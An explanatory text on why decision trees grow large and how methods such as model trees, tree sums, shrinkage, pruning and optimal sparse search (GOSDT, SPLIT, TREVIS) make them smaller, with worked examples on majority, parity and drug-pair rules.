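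This weakens a tree's "what if" explanations. "If the house were larger than 100.5 square metres, the estimate would be €205,000" is true of the model, and so is "adding a square metre to a house of 99 square metres would not change the estimate". Either would mislead an owner who took it as advice about the housing market. In the eight-leaf staircase for y = x, two cases at 0.124 and 0.126 get predictions of 0.0625 and 0.1875, a gap more than 60 times the true one, while two cases at 0.001 and 0.124 get the same prediction.

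When the true relationship is smooth, a threshold's position has no meaning of its own. A tree fitted to y = x splits first at 0.5 only because 0.5 is the middle of the data. If the training cases ran from 0 to 0.6, it would split at 0.3, even though the relationship is the same. A loan applicant who learns that an income of €31,000 would have led to approval may reasonably suppose that something important happens at €31,000, but the number may only reflect who applied in the past.

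A depth limit can also make additive effects look like an interaction, so that the tree's "what if" statements are true of the model but false of the data. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ have additive effects, and a tree of depth 2 splits on x₁ at the root, on x₂ on the left and on x₃ on the right. According to the tree, x₃ makes no difference for people on the left, and x₂ makes no difference for people on the right.

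Some real rules have thresholds, such as an age limit or a tax band, and a tree can state these simply. A linear model, by contrast, gives a simple description only if the analyst has found the right scale. If prices rise with the logarithm of floor area, a straight line in square metres will be wrong, and the analyst has to transform the feature first. Molnar notes that a tree works equally well with any transformation that keeps the values in the same order.

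### Linear models in the leaves

The most direct fix is a model tree, in which each leaf predicts a linear function of the features instead of a constant. A model tree needs no splits to represent y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, because a single leaf with three weights is the linear model.

Roselli and Frank (2025), in *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees*, tested how far putting linear models in the leaves can shrink a tree. They used a mathematical solver to choose the splits and the linear models together, in trees with at most four leaves. They compared these with trees of the same maximum size that predict a constant in each leaf, and with pruned CART trees. The table shows the average number of leaves and the relative absolute error for four of their 20 regression datasets. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is as bad as always predicting the average.

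| Dataset | Linear leaves, at most four | Constant leaves, at most four | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 4.0 leaves, error 0.04 | 3.9 leaves, error 0.56 | 910 leaves, error 0.05 |
| Titanic | 2.8 leaves, error 0.38 | 1.1 leaves, error 0.85 | 7 leaves, error 0.40 |
| Debutanizer | 3.9 leaves, error 0.77 | 3.4 leaves, error 0.91 | 208 leaves, error 0.54 |
| Long | 3.2 leaves, error 0.44 | 2.1 leaves, error 0.24 | 29 leaves, error 0.06 |

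The staircase problem appears in real data on Balloon, where CART needed about 910 leaves to match four lines. The last two rows show that this doesn't happen on every dataset. On Debutanizer four lines were not enough, and on Long the linear leaves did worse than constants. Over all 20 datasets, the small model trees had the lowest error, or tied for it, on nine, and CART did on eight. The solver almost always reached its one-hour limit when it had to place more than one split, so better trees of the same size may exist.

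The number of leaves in a model tree understates how much a person has to read, because each leaf holds a separate linear model for every class. On Balance, a classification dataset with four features and three classes, the model trees averaged 2.2 leaves and 89.4 percent accuracy, compared with 52 leaves and 77.8 percent for CART, but those 2.2 leaves contain about 26 weights in total. A linear support vector machine, which has no splits, reached 91.5 percent on the same data. It seems sensible to try the plain linear model first, since on data like these the splits give a person more to read without improving accuracy.

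Roselli and Frank acknowledge that readability now depends on the number of features and how many of the weights are zero, as well as on the size of the tree. A feature can have a different weight in every leaf, so no single weight describes its effect. In one experiment, on data about cars' fuel consumption, they separated the features used in the tree from those used in the linear models. They allowed splits only on the number of cylinders, the car's model and its origin, and used weight, horsepower and the other measurements only in the linear models. The error fell from 0.39 to 0.33, with about seven leaves on average. A reader can first use the tree to find the type of car and then look up the slopes for that type.

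A tree with linear models in its leaves can still jump at a threshold, because the lines on the two sides need not meet. *A Powerful Random Forest Featuring Linear Extensions (RaFFLE)* (2025) describes an algorithm, PILOT, that can join them. At each node, PILOT compares five options: a constant, two constants, one straight line, two separate lines, and a broken line whose halves meet at the threshold. It chooses the option with the best fit after a penalty for extra parameters. For Molnar's house, a broken line would change the price of each extra square metre at 100.5 without a jump in the total price.

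Fitting a regression for every candidate split also takes much longer than computing averages. *CLARITree* (2026) saves time by updating each regression instead of refitting it, and looks ahead when choosing splits to get closer to the best tree.

### Sums of small trees

Another repair keeps constant leaves but adds up the predictions of several trees. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, FIGS. The paper's example is an outcome that gains 1 if x₁ is positive and another 1 if x₂ and x₃ are both positive. Two separate trees need three splits in total, one for x₁ and two for x₂ and x₃. A single tree needs five, because it has to repeat the splits on x₂ and x₃ on both sides of the split on x₁.

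In general, the number of leaves a single tree needs is the product of the numbers of steps in each feature, while a sum of trees, one for each feature, needs only their total. With eight steps in each of three features, a single tree needs 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 leaves, and a sum of three trees needs 8 + 8 + 8 = 24.

FIGS determines the number of trees during fitting. At each step it computes the residuals of the current trees, finds the best split in every leaf of every tree and the best first split for a new tree, and makes the split that reduces squared error the most. The analyst limits the total number of splits. FIGS can split deeper within one tree to capture an interaction, or start a new tree when effects are additive.

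On average, FIGS predicted better than CART and other rule-based methods when limited to very few splits. On two large datasets, about credit and reoffending, it beat a random forest of 100 trees while using fewer than 15 splits. On a small diabetes dataset, it began to overfit after about ten splits.

The researchers also tested FIGS on children with possible injuries, where a rule has to catch nearly all the real cases and should clear as many uninjured children as possible. When required to catch 96 percent of cervical spine injuries, FIGS cleared 24 percent of the uninjured children and CART cleared 1.5 percent. At 92 percent, the two were almost equal (39.1 percent for FIGS and 38.6 percent for CART). For brain injuries at the strictest requirement, 98 percent, both did badly, though CART did slightly better.

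FIGS also has theoretical support. A sum of trees reaches the n^(−2/3) rate if the groups of features are independent, each tree needs only one feature, and someone who knows the true function chooses the splits. This removes the penalty that Tan, Agarwal and Yu found for single trees. The result does not prove that FIGS will choose those splits from limited data.

The drawback of adding trees together is that no single path accounts for a prediction. A reader has to follow one path in each tree and add the results, and a "what if" statement about a feature may involve more than one tree. Explainable boosting machines require the same kind of addition. Each tree still has steps, so the prediction still jumps. Tan, Singh and colleagues also caution against reading the separate trees as separate causes, and see no reason in principle to think that a sum of trees is closer to the true process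 than a single tree. Doctors may still find the separation natural in the group's model for neck injuries in young children, which had one tree for symptoms, one for how the injury happened and one for its severity.

### Shrinking the leaf values

Hierarchical shrinkage leaves every split where it is and changes only the numbers in the leaves. Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, start from the sum of split contributions used earlier to explain the bike tree. They divide each contribution by

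1 + λ/N

where N is the number of training cases in the node before the split and λ is a constant that the analyst tunes. Suppose that λ is 10 and a split adds 10 to the prediction. If the node held 1,000 cases, the contribution hardly changes, at 9.9. If it held only 20 cases, the contribution drops to 6.7. Predictions based on little evidence thus move towards the averages of the larger groups above them, so each leaf borrows information from cases outside it.

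For trees with 15 leaves, this raised CART's AUC by an average of 6.2 percent on eight classification datasets and its R² by an average of 9.8 percent on eight regression datasets. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and R² is the share of variance explained. The gains were usually larger for small datasets and for trees with more leaves.

*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) included shrunken trees in a later comparison on 26 classification datasets, with much less favourable results. Their average accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of CART's at every depth from 2 to 6. The two results can both be right, because shrinkage changes the predicted probabilities, which affects the ranking of cases, but often leaves the most likely class unchanged. Many of the later datasets also had thousands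 of cases or more, so there was less noise to remove. Shrinkage therefore looks most useful when data are scarce and a person will act on the probability itself.

Shrinkage keeps the tree's questions and its jumps in prediction, but makes the jumps smaller. In an ordinary tree, a risk of 30 percent means that 30 percent of the training cases in that leaf had the outcome. After shrinkage, the risk is a blend of the rates in several groups, so the reader can no longer check it by counting the cases in the leaf. Shrinkage can also make a larger tree more accurate than a smaller one, and larger trees are harder to read.

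### Splits on shape functions

Upadhya and Cohen instead change the test at each node. Their splits can send any set of a feature's ranges to the left, so a single node might separate very low and very high body temperatures from normal ones. Each split uses what they call a shape function, which assigns each value to a side. To build one, their algorithm grows a small tree on a single feature to divide its values into ranges, then assigns the ranges to the two sides so that the groups are as pure as possible.

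In a toy example, this reduced a tree from six splits to two. On the 26 datasets, accuracy averaged 83.7 percent at depth 4, against 82.3 percent for CART, and 86.2 percent at depth 6, against 85.1 percent. Allowing three branches at each node raised the averages to 85.9 percent at depth 4 and 87.8 percent at depth 6. A few datasets gained far more than the average. On Avila, the accuracy of depth-6 trees rose from 65 percent to 82 percent, and to nearly 100 percent with three branches.

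Trees that split on shape functions need fewer splits than ordinary trees when a feature's effect changes direction, but not when the effect is a steady slope. The best way to divide y = x into two groups is still to cut it at 0.5, which an ordinary threshold can do, so the sum of three features still takes 512 leaves.

Splitting a feature into several ranges at one node also moves some of the complexity from the tree's structure into its nodes. In Upadhya and Cohen's tree for predicting relevance from people's eye movements, each of these nodes would take at least three additional ordinary splits to reproduce, and their search allowed as many as 64 ranges in one node. A path can still be short, as when a condition requires a title to have 4 or 5 words. But a node that alternates between branches many times needs a chart, and a depth of 3 no longer guarantees that a person can remember the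 questions. Upadhya and Cohen accept that such nodes may take more effort to read, and they leave to future user studies whether fewer but harder questions are easier to follow.

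## Why do trees grow so quickly?

A tree of depth d can have up to 2^d leaves, because each extra level can double the number by splitting every leaf in two. The maximum is 128 leaves at depth 7 and 1,048,576 at depth 20. Most trees have far fewer. But some relationships that a person can state in one sentence produce trees close to the maximum, and noisy data can enlarge a tree even when the relationship is very simple.

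### Why most trees are smaller than 2^d

The smallest tree of depth d is a chain, in which every split has a leaf on at least one side, and it has d + 1 leaves. A tree of depth 10 can therefore have anywhere from 11 to 1,024 leaves.

Learned trees usually fall in between because their branches end at different depths. The algorithm stops splitting a node once all its cases have the same outcome, which may happen after two questions on one path and ten on another. Splits also tend to be uneven. If 95 of 100 cases go left, only five remain to divide on the right. Every leaf also needs at least one training case, so a tree grown from 1,000 cases can have at most 1,000 leaves at any depth, or 50 if the analyst requires at least 20 cases in each.

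*Generalization in decision trees and DNF* argues that this unevenness makes the number of leaves an imperfect measure of complexity. Standard learning theory suggests that the data needed to train a tree should grow at least in proportion to its size, but experiments had suggested otherwise. If a few leaves handle most of the cases, a large tree behaves much like a small one. It can also be nearly as easy to read. If five leaves of a 100-leaf tree cover 95 percent of cases, a reader needs only five paths to explain those predictions, though explaining any other case requires one of the remaining 95 paths.

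### Majority votes

Suppose a clinic diagnoses a condition whenever a patient has at least five of nine symptoms. A linear model can give each symptom a weight of 1 and check whether the sum reaches 5, but a decision tree needs 252 leaves to represent the rule exactly.

The number follows from symmetry. Every symptom counts the same, so partway down a path it matters only how many yeses and noes there have been so far. Let a be the number of further yeses that would guarantee a diagnosis, and b the number of further noes that would rule it out. Let L(a, b) be the number of leaves that the tree still needs from that point. A yes lowers a by one and a no lowers b by one, whichever symptom the tree tests next, so

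L(a, b) = L(a − 1, b) + L(a, b − 1)

Once a or b reaches 0 the outcome is certain and one leaf is enough. This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and its solution is C(a + b, a), the number of ways to choose a items from a + b. In a majority vote over n = 2k + 1 features, a and b both start at k + 1. The tree therefore has

C(2k + 2, k + 1) leaves.

With three features, for example, L(1, 1) is 2, L(1, 2) and L(2, 1) are both 3, and the whole tree has 3 + 3 = 6 leaves. Asking the questions in a different order doesn't change the number of leaves. It changes only if a question is repeated or asked after the outcome is certain, and either makes the tree larger.

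| Yes-or-no features | Leaves for a majority vote | Ceiling of 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 32 |
| 11 | 924 | 2,048 |
| 21 | 705,432 | 2,097,152 |

A tree for a majority vote over n features also has the maximum possible depth. *On the Quantum Black-Box Complexity of Majority* cites the classical result that such a tree must test all n features in the worst case. With 21 features, the first 20 answers may split ten to ten, so the last one decides the vote. The shortest path takes 11 questions, and the average is about 18 if the answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no.

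A rule that counts features can have a small or large tree, depending on its threshold. By the same recursion, "at least t of n" needs C(n + 1, t) leaves. With 21 features, "at least one" needs only 22 leaves, because the tree is a chain that stops at the first yes. "At least two" needs 231. The tree is largest when the threshold is near the middle, because most combinations of answers then leave the outcome undecided until many features have been checked.

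As in the staircase problem, but with yes-or-no features, a short tree is a poor substitute for an exact one. With 21 independent features, each equally likely to be yes or no, a single split agrees with their majority 59 percent of the time. A tree limited to seven questions per path does best by taking the majority of seven features. It then has 70 leaves and is right about 70 percent of the time.

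### Parity

Interactions between two features were a reason to prefer a tree to a linear model, but a tree can fail completely when many features interact. For example, a stairwell light might have a switch on each of ten floors, and flipping any switch turns the light on or off. If the light is off when every switch is down, it is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. Mathematicians call this function parity, or exclusive-or when there are only two switches.

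Suppose ten switches control a light, and flipping any one of them turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. A decision tree that predicts whether the light is on must test all ten switches on every path, because if a path skipped one, the light could still be either on or off. The tree therefore needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. This kind of function is called parity, and a tree for parity over n binary features needs 2ⁿ leaves.

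If all combinations are equally common, even a tree stopped at depth 9 is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Listing the cases as rules does not help much either, because it takes 512 rules with ten conditions each. A linear model without product terms also does no better than guessing, because the best weight for every switch is zero. If the switches are coded as −1 and +1, the product of all ten is enough, but an analyst who didn't know which product to use would have 1,023 to choose from.

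Few real outcomes reverse whenever any one feature changes, so parity is best treated as an upper limit on the tree size that interactions alone can justify. The drug examples suited a tree because the harm required every condition to hold. In such cases a tree can stop at the first condition that fails, so it has only m + 1 leaves for m conditions. For ten conditions, that is 11 leaves, compared with 1,024 for parity.

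### Repeated subtrees

Even conditions that a small tree can represent individually require a large tree when several of them are joined by "or". Suppose there are k dangerous pairs of drugs, with no drug in more than one pair, and a patient is at risk if they take both drugs in any pair.

The tree might start with the first drug of the first pair. If the patient doesn't take it, the tree has to check the remaining k − 1 pairs. If the patient does take it, the tree tests the second drug, and a patient who takes both is at risk. A patient who takes only the first drug still needs checking for the remaining k − 1 pairs, with exactly the same questions as before. The tree contains that whole subtree twice, so the number of leaves T(k) satisfies

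T(k) = 2T(k − 1) + 1, with T(0) = 1,

which gives T(k) = 2^(k+1) − 1. Two pairs take 7 leaves, three take 15 and ten take 2,047. The questions about the tenth pair appear in 512 separate places. A rule list, which a person reads from the top until a rule applies, needs ten rules, one for each pair, and a final line stating that everyone else is safe.

Reordering the questions can't prevent this growth. Some patients take exactly one drug from each of the k pairs. There are 2^k such combinations, all safe. Adding any of the k drugs a patient doesn't take would complete a pair, so the path to that patient's "safe" leaf must test all k of them. Patients with different combinations therefore can't share a leaf. With ten pairs, the tree needs at least 1,024 "safe" leaves.

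Pagallo and Haussler (1990), in *Boolean Feature Discovery in Empirical Learning*, traced the problem to testing only one original feature at a time. They pointed out that functions with a short description as an "or" of "and"s may have no small tree of this kind. Their solution was to let the algorithm build combined features while it learns. If "takes both drugs in the first pair" can be a single test, the tree for ten pairs becomes a chain with 11 leaves. In their experiments on randomly generated functions with short descriptions, two methods of this type did better than a standard tree learner. An additive model with a term for each pair also avoids the repetition if it finds the right pairs.

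One reason trees grow quickly is that their branches can divide but never rejoin. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* considers a group of cases for which the answer to one question is yes or the answer to another is no. The tree has to split on one of the questions first, which divides the group between two nodes, and the standard algorithm cannot merge them. Combining questions in advance could avoid this, but there are too many combinations to try them all.

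### Trees against rule sets

A rule set predicts yes if at least one of its rules applies, and each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and". Any tree for a yes-or-no outcome can be turned into a rule set by making each path to yes a rule. Turning a rule set into a tree can produce a much larger model, as the drug pairs show.

In *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, Chiu (2025) argues for using rule sets rather than trees to describe which people benefit most from a treatment such as job training. Every path in a tree must include a condition on the feature at the root, even if that feature is irrelevant to the group the path describes. Rules have no such restriction. An analyst may therefore have to allow deeper trees to match even a modest rule set, and Chiu worries that this also allows trees that nobody can read.

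Chiu's example is the rule set "Z and Y and X, or Z and Y and W". Each rule has three conditions, but a tree needs depth 4, and a tree of that depth can have 16 leaves. Chiu says that such a tree cannot begin with Z or Y, but a tree with just five leaves can test Z, then Y, then X, and test W only if X is false. Depth was a poor limit in this case, and limiting the number of leaves instead would allow this small tree while excluding the large ones. Rule sets still have an advantage when the rules share no conditions, as with the drug pairs.

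*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) sets a stricter standard for a company that must tell customers why they did or did not receive a promotion. The whole policy must fit in one sentence of at most five clauses, joined by "and", "or" or exclusive-or. Zhang rejects both large trees and long rule lists. A sales representative cannot read out an entire list in conversation, and tracing one customer's path explains only that customer's result.

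Zhang shows that any sentence with l clauses can be written as a tree of depth l, although many trees of that depth have no equivalent sentence with l clauses. The tree may be much larger than the sentence. For example, five clauses joined by exclusive-or form a parity function, which needs a tree with 32 leaves.

Using data on 176,961 households from a retailer's experiment with a $10 discount, Zhang's method selected a policy described by a three-clause sentence of the form "A and not B, or C", where the clauses described past spending. A tree can express this almost as briefly, with four leaves, by testing C first. The policy earned 7.5 percent less profit than the best black-box method, which used a deep neural network, but 16 percent more than sending the discount to everyone.

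Direct comparisons of learned models give mixed results. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) describes neural networks whose weights can be translated into rules. The rules were fewer and shorter than the paths in ordinary decision trees. They had little size advantage over optimal sparse trees, which minimise training error plus a penalty for each leaf. The rules were more compact on the Monk dataset and the trees were more compact on Mushroom, though the rules predicted better. The comparison counts every path in a tree as a rule, which favours the rule set when the outcome is yes or no, because a rule set can leave out the paths that lead to no.

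A more compact model can also perform worse. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) trained a rule list and several other readable models to control simulated machines. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the list was more compact than two kinds of tree, but it scored more than 76 points lower than either and did worse than both in all 15 runs. On Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, it trailed by about 15 points, which was close to a tie. But on a task with doors and keys, rules about relations between objects carried over to new situations better than trees did. Which format is shorter, and which works better, thus depends on the problem.

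### Fewer cases in every leaf

Each split divides the training cases, so deeper trees have fewer cases in each leaf, which computer scientists call fragmentation. A balanced tree of depth 7 grown on 1,000 cases has about eight in each leaf. If four of the eight people in a leaf defaulted on a loan, the estimated risk is 50 percent, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. At depth 3, each leaf would have 125 people, and the standard error for the same estimate would be about 4.5 points.

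Catlett (1991) notes in *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* that the lower nodes of a tree often test irrelevant features and fit the noise in the few cases that reach them. In a path, these conditions look the same as the ones near the root, which may be based on thousands of cases.

Repeated subtrees make fragmentation worse, because the algorithm has to learn each copy separately. Suppose there are five dangerous pairs of drugs and 1,000 patients, and half of the patients take each drug, independently of the other drugs. About 250 patients take both drugs in the fifth pair, which is ample evidence of the danger. But in a tree that tests the pairs one after another, only about 316 patients reach the fifth pair, spread over 16 copies of its test. The copies have 20 patients on average, and the smallest has about four. A greedy algorithm might find the fifth pair in some branches and split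 on an irrelevant feature in others. A reader could then easily conclude that the fifth pair is dangerous only in combination with certain other drugs.

Merging similar nodes afterwards only partly solves the problem. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* points out that fragmentation higher in the tree may already have led to poor splits before there are any nodes to merge.

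### Trees that keep growing with the data

The algorithm often uses extra data to make more splits, partly because of noise. If the tree stayed the same size, the extra data would put more cases in each leaf instead.

Suppose that the outcome is yes whenever a single feature is above its midpoint, but that one record in ten, chosen at random, has the wrong outcome. The correct tree has two leaves and matches the recorded outcome for 90 percent of new records, the most any model can achieve. If the algorithm keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, it has to separate the wrong records from their neighbours. The tree then has about 180 leaves when trained on 1,000 records and about 1,800 when trained on 10,000, and it matches the outcome for only 82 percent of new records. Pruning should remove most of these splits, but this doesn't always work.

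Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, measured how much pruned trees grow as training data is added. They trained C4.5, a tree-growing program, on 19 public datasets with five pruning methods, adding 5 percent of the training data at a time. For each dataset, they found the point at which accuracy came within about 1 percent of its value on the full data, and checked whether the tree kept growing beyond it.

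With C4.5's default pruning, accuracy on 16 of the 19 datasets levelled off before all the training data had been used, but the trees kept growing roughly linearly as more data was added. Trees trained on only enough data to reach that plateau were on average 38 percent smaller than trees trained on all the data, and less accurate by under 0.2 percentage points. The smaller trees were more accurate on eight of the 16 datasets and less accurate on the other eight. A bank that retrains its tree on a longer history of loans may therefore give applicants longer explanations without making better decisions. Switching from trees to rules may not prevent this, because programs that learn rule sets can show the same growth.

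Catlett's earlier results seem to contradict this. On ten noisy datasets, doubling the training data made pruned trees about 30 to 90 percent larger, but it also made them significantly more accurate every time. The results disagree partly because of what counts as an improvement. On six of the ten datasets, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, which Oates and Jensen would have treated as no change. But on one of these, a thyroid dataset, the error rate fell from 0.91 to 0.56 percent, so the larger tree made over a third fewer mistakes. Other datasets showed larger gains. For positions in the board game Othello, the error rate fell from 20.8 to 16.8 percent. Whether the added accuracy justifies the extra leaves depends on how serious the remaining errors are.

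Catlett also found a hint that noise drives much of the growth. On the noisy datasets, tree size rose roughly in proportion to the amount of training data, but on noise-free data from the Space Shuttle it rose closer to the cube root of that amount. At that rate, eight times as much data would only double the size of the tree.

If discarding cases at random makes a tree smaller with little loss of accuracy, a more elaborate method of selecting cases has to do better to be worth using. *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* applied this test to ROBUST-C4.5, which removes outlying records before growing the final tree. Much of the reduction in size came from having fewer cases. Pruning is still a better way to get a small tree than discarding data. In all ten of Catlett's datasets, a tree grown on the full training set and then pruned was more accurate than a tree of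 the same size grown on a tenth of the cases.

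## How much smaller can better learning methods make a tree?

Many learned trees are larger than the data require because greedy learning made a poor split near the root or kept splitting after only noise was left. Analysts can limit a greedy tree's growth, prune it afterward, or search directly for the best small tree. A direct search can produce a tree about a fifth of the size with almost the same accuracy, but it takes far more computing time.

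### Limits and pruning

The simplest way to limit a tree's size is to limit its depth. This caps the number of leaves, but it stops every branch at the same level, even where one more split would help a lot. A minimum leaf size blocks splits that would leave too few cases on one side. This keeps the leaf averages reliable, but it can hide small groups that matter. If every leaf must hold at least 50 patients, the tree cannot isolate 30 patients who take a dangerous pair of drugs.

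Cost-complexity pruning, the method that comes with CART, lets the tree grow large and then cuts it back. It looks for the version of the tree with the lowest value of

error + α × number of leaves

where the error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, and α is the price of a leaf.

Suppose a bank grows a tree from 1,000 past loans, and one node holds 40 applicants, of whom 12 defaulted. If that node were a leaf, it would predict repayment and make 12 mistakes. CART has instead grown a branch with four leaves below it, which makes 7 mistakes. With α at 0.002, the branch costs 0.007 + 4 × 0.002 = 0.015 and the single leaf costs 0.012 + 0.002 = 0.014, so pruning cuts the branch. With α at 0.001, the branch costs 0.011 and the leaf 0.013, so the branch stays. In general, a branch should go when

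α > (error as a leaf − error as a branch) / (leaves in the branch − 1)

CART cuts the branch whose value on the right is lowest, then repeats the calculation until only the root is left. This produces a series of smaller and smaller trees. The analyst usually picks one by cross-validation, which trains on most of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this with a different part held back each time.

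Pruning removes splits from the bottom up, so it can't correct a bad split at the top. In the exclusive-or example, where taking exactly one of two drugs causes harm, greedy learning may split first on an irrelevant feature, such as whether the patient was born on an even date. The tree then has to test both drugs on each side, which takes eight leaves instead of four. Cutting back either side creates mistakes, and pruning can't merge the two sides. By the formula above, the weakest branch is the whole tree, at 0.5/7, or about 0.07 per leaf. As α rises, the tree therefore goes straight from eight leaves to one, and the correct four-leaf tree is never a candidate.

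Less extreme versions of this problem are common. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, generated noise-free data from random trees of depth 3, which have at most eight leaves. When they limited CART to depth 3, its accuracy levelled off at 98 percent as they added data. Without the limit, it reached 100 percent but used 11 leaves when eight were enough.

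### Searching all trees at once

An optimal sparse tree minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

over all trees up to a chosen depth. This is the pruning formula with λ in place of α, but pruning compares only cut-back versions of one greedy tree. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases, an extra leaf has to correct more than ten mistakes to be worth adding.

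The penalty is easy to set too high. An analyst who wants at most eight leaves might set λ to 1/8. A perfect tree with eight leaves then scores 8 × 0.125 = 1. A single leaf that always predicts the more common of two classes scores at most 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the search returns a tree with no splits. Van der Linden and colleagues point out this error in earlier experiments.

A full search can also minimise mistakes directly, which greedy learning cannot do well. Suppose a node holds 80 people who repaid and 20 who defaulted. A split puts 50 repayers on the left, and the other 30 repayers and all 20 defaulters on the right. Both sides still predict repayment, so the number of mistakes stays at 20. But the defaulters are now concentrated on one side, where the next split may separate them, and Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24. Greedy learning needs a measure that reflects this progress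 because it chooses each split before the later ones are made. A full search compares finished trees, and van der Linden and colleagues found that optimising Gini impurity over whole trees gave significantly worse predictions than optimising accuracy.

The difficulty is the number of trees. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal tree is NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P equals NP. The proof concerns the worst case and places no fixed limit on the size of the tree. He and Little (2025), in *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time*, show that the problem becomes polynomial once the number of splits is fixed. With K splits, N training cases and M candidate splits to choose from, their algorithm takes time proportional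 to at most

K! × N × M^K

With 100 candidate splits, growing the tree from three splits to four multiplies this bound by 400. Even a polynomial running time can therefore be far too long, so exact methods concentrate on small trees.

Two ideas make the search practical. The first is dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. With ten yes-or-no features, there are about 19 trillion full trees of depth 4, even if no path uses a feature twice. But the best way to continue from a node depends only on which cases are there and how many levels remain. Patients on both drugs form the same group whichever drug the tree splits on first. At most 4,521 different groups can occur across all those trees, so the search can solve each group separately and combine the results.

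The second idea, branch and bound, discards subtrees without building them. Take 1,000 cases and a λ of 0.01, and suppose a group would produce eight mistakes as a leaf. The leaf's error plus penalty is 0.008 + 0.01 = 0.018. Any split creates at least two leaves, whose penalties alone total 0.02, so the search can ignore everything below this node. It can also compare splits. If it has already found a tree that starts with income and has a total error plus penalty of 0.12, and can show that the two sides of a split on age must total at least 0.14, it drops every tree that starts with age.

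He and Little object that storing subproblems generally takes too much memory to be practical. This is a serious concern when a feature has thousands of thresholds. Most programs avoid the problem by allowing only a few thresholds per feature. Van der Linden and colleagues allowed ten per feature and needed at most 4 gigabytes of memory, but the resulting tree is optimal only among trees that use those thresholds.

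### From OSDT to SPLIT and TREVIS

OSDT (optimal sparse decision trees) applied branch and bound to the sparse-tree objective in 2019. Its successor, GOSDT (2020), made the search faster and more general. A later version took candidate thresholds from a boosted ensemble and used the ensemble's mistakes to guess how well a tree could do, which let it discard more subtrees. Searching for a depth-5 tree could still take many minutes.

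Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that the best trees for a dataset mostly make greedy choices near their leaves. Greedy splits harm a tree most near the root, where they affect every case and every later question. The SPLIT algorithm therefore searches all combinations of splits down to a chosen level and builds the rest greedily. It then keeps the top of the tree and replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones.

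For a tree of depth 5, the fastest choice is to search the top two levels fully, which is enough to find the exclusive-or pattern between two drugs. In theory, the saving over a full search at this depth grows with the square of the number of features, so it can be very large when there are hundreds. On a dataset of bike rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. Their scores on unseen data were similar once the penalty for leaves was included. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, which looks only one level ahead at each node, usually took about a second. When the penalty was so high that the best tree had very few leaves, SPLIT could be slightly slower than GOSDT, but both finished in about a second.

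SPLIT does not guarantee an optimal tree, but Babbar and colleagues prove that greedy learning under the same limits never scores better than SPLIT on the training data. They also construct data on which SPLIT is almost always right while greedy learning does little better than guessing.

*Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) introduces TREVIS, which searches among whole trees instead of building one split by split. It starts with 20,000 random trees of depth 5 or less for the dataset. A neural network learns to turn each tree into a list of 60 numbers and to turn such lists back into trees. A second, smaller network learns to predict a tree's score from its list. TREVIS then adjusts 50,000 random lists in small steps to raise the predicted score, turns the 500 most promising lists into trees, and keeps the tree that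 does best on real data.

The researchers compared it with other methods on 18 classification datasets, each with between 150 and about 45,000 cases. They measured performance with the weighted F1-score, which balances false alarms against missed cases in each class and equals 1 for perfect predictions. All three methods in the table used the same reduced set of thresholds.

| Method | Average F1 | Average leaves | Average training time |
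|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.832 | 11.9 | 0.013 seconds |
| GOSDT | 0.841 | 11.1 | 976 seconds |
| TREVIS | 0.841 | 8.9 | 491 seconds |

DL8.5, an optimal method that limits depth but does not penalise leaves, had the highest average F1, 0.851, but needed 19.4 leaves. TREVIS used two or three fewer leaves than GOSDT and CART, but it took about eight minutes to train and does not guarantee that no better tree exists. It did not always give the smallest tree. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it used 13 leaves and CART used eight, with almost the same F1. Eight minutes of training matters little for a tree that people will consult for years, but CART is already close enough that an analyst should try it first.

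### The gain from optimal search

For years, studies disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Bertsimas and Dunn (2017) reported that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate, while Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2021) found that CART, a greedy method, was often more accurate. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the results differed mostly because only the first study gave both methods the same depth limit. In the second study, greedy trees could grow to depth 30, while one of the optimal methods had such a high penalty that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

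Van der Linden and colleagues repeated the comparison on 109 two-class datasets of 250 to 100,000 cases each, tuning both methods by cross-validation. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate than CART trees on unseen data, by 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were about five times larger. The main gain from a full search is therefore a smaller tree. On an electricity price dataset with 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred.

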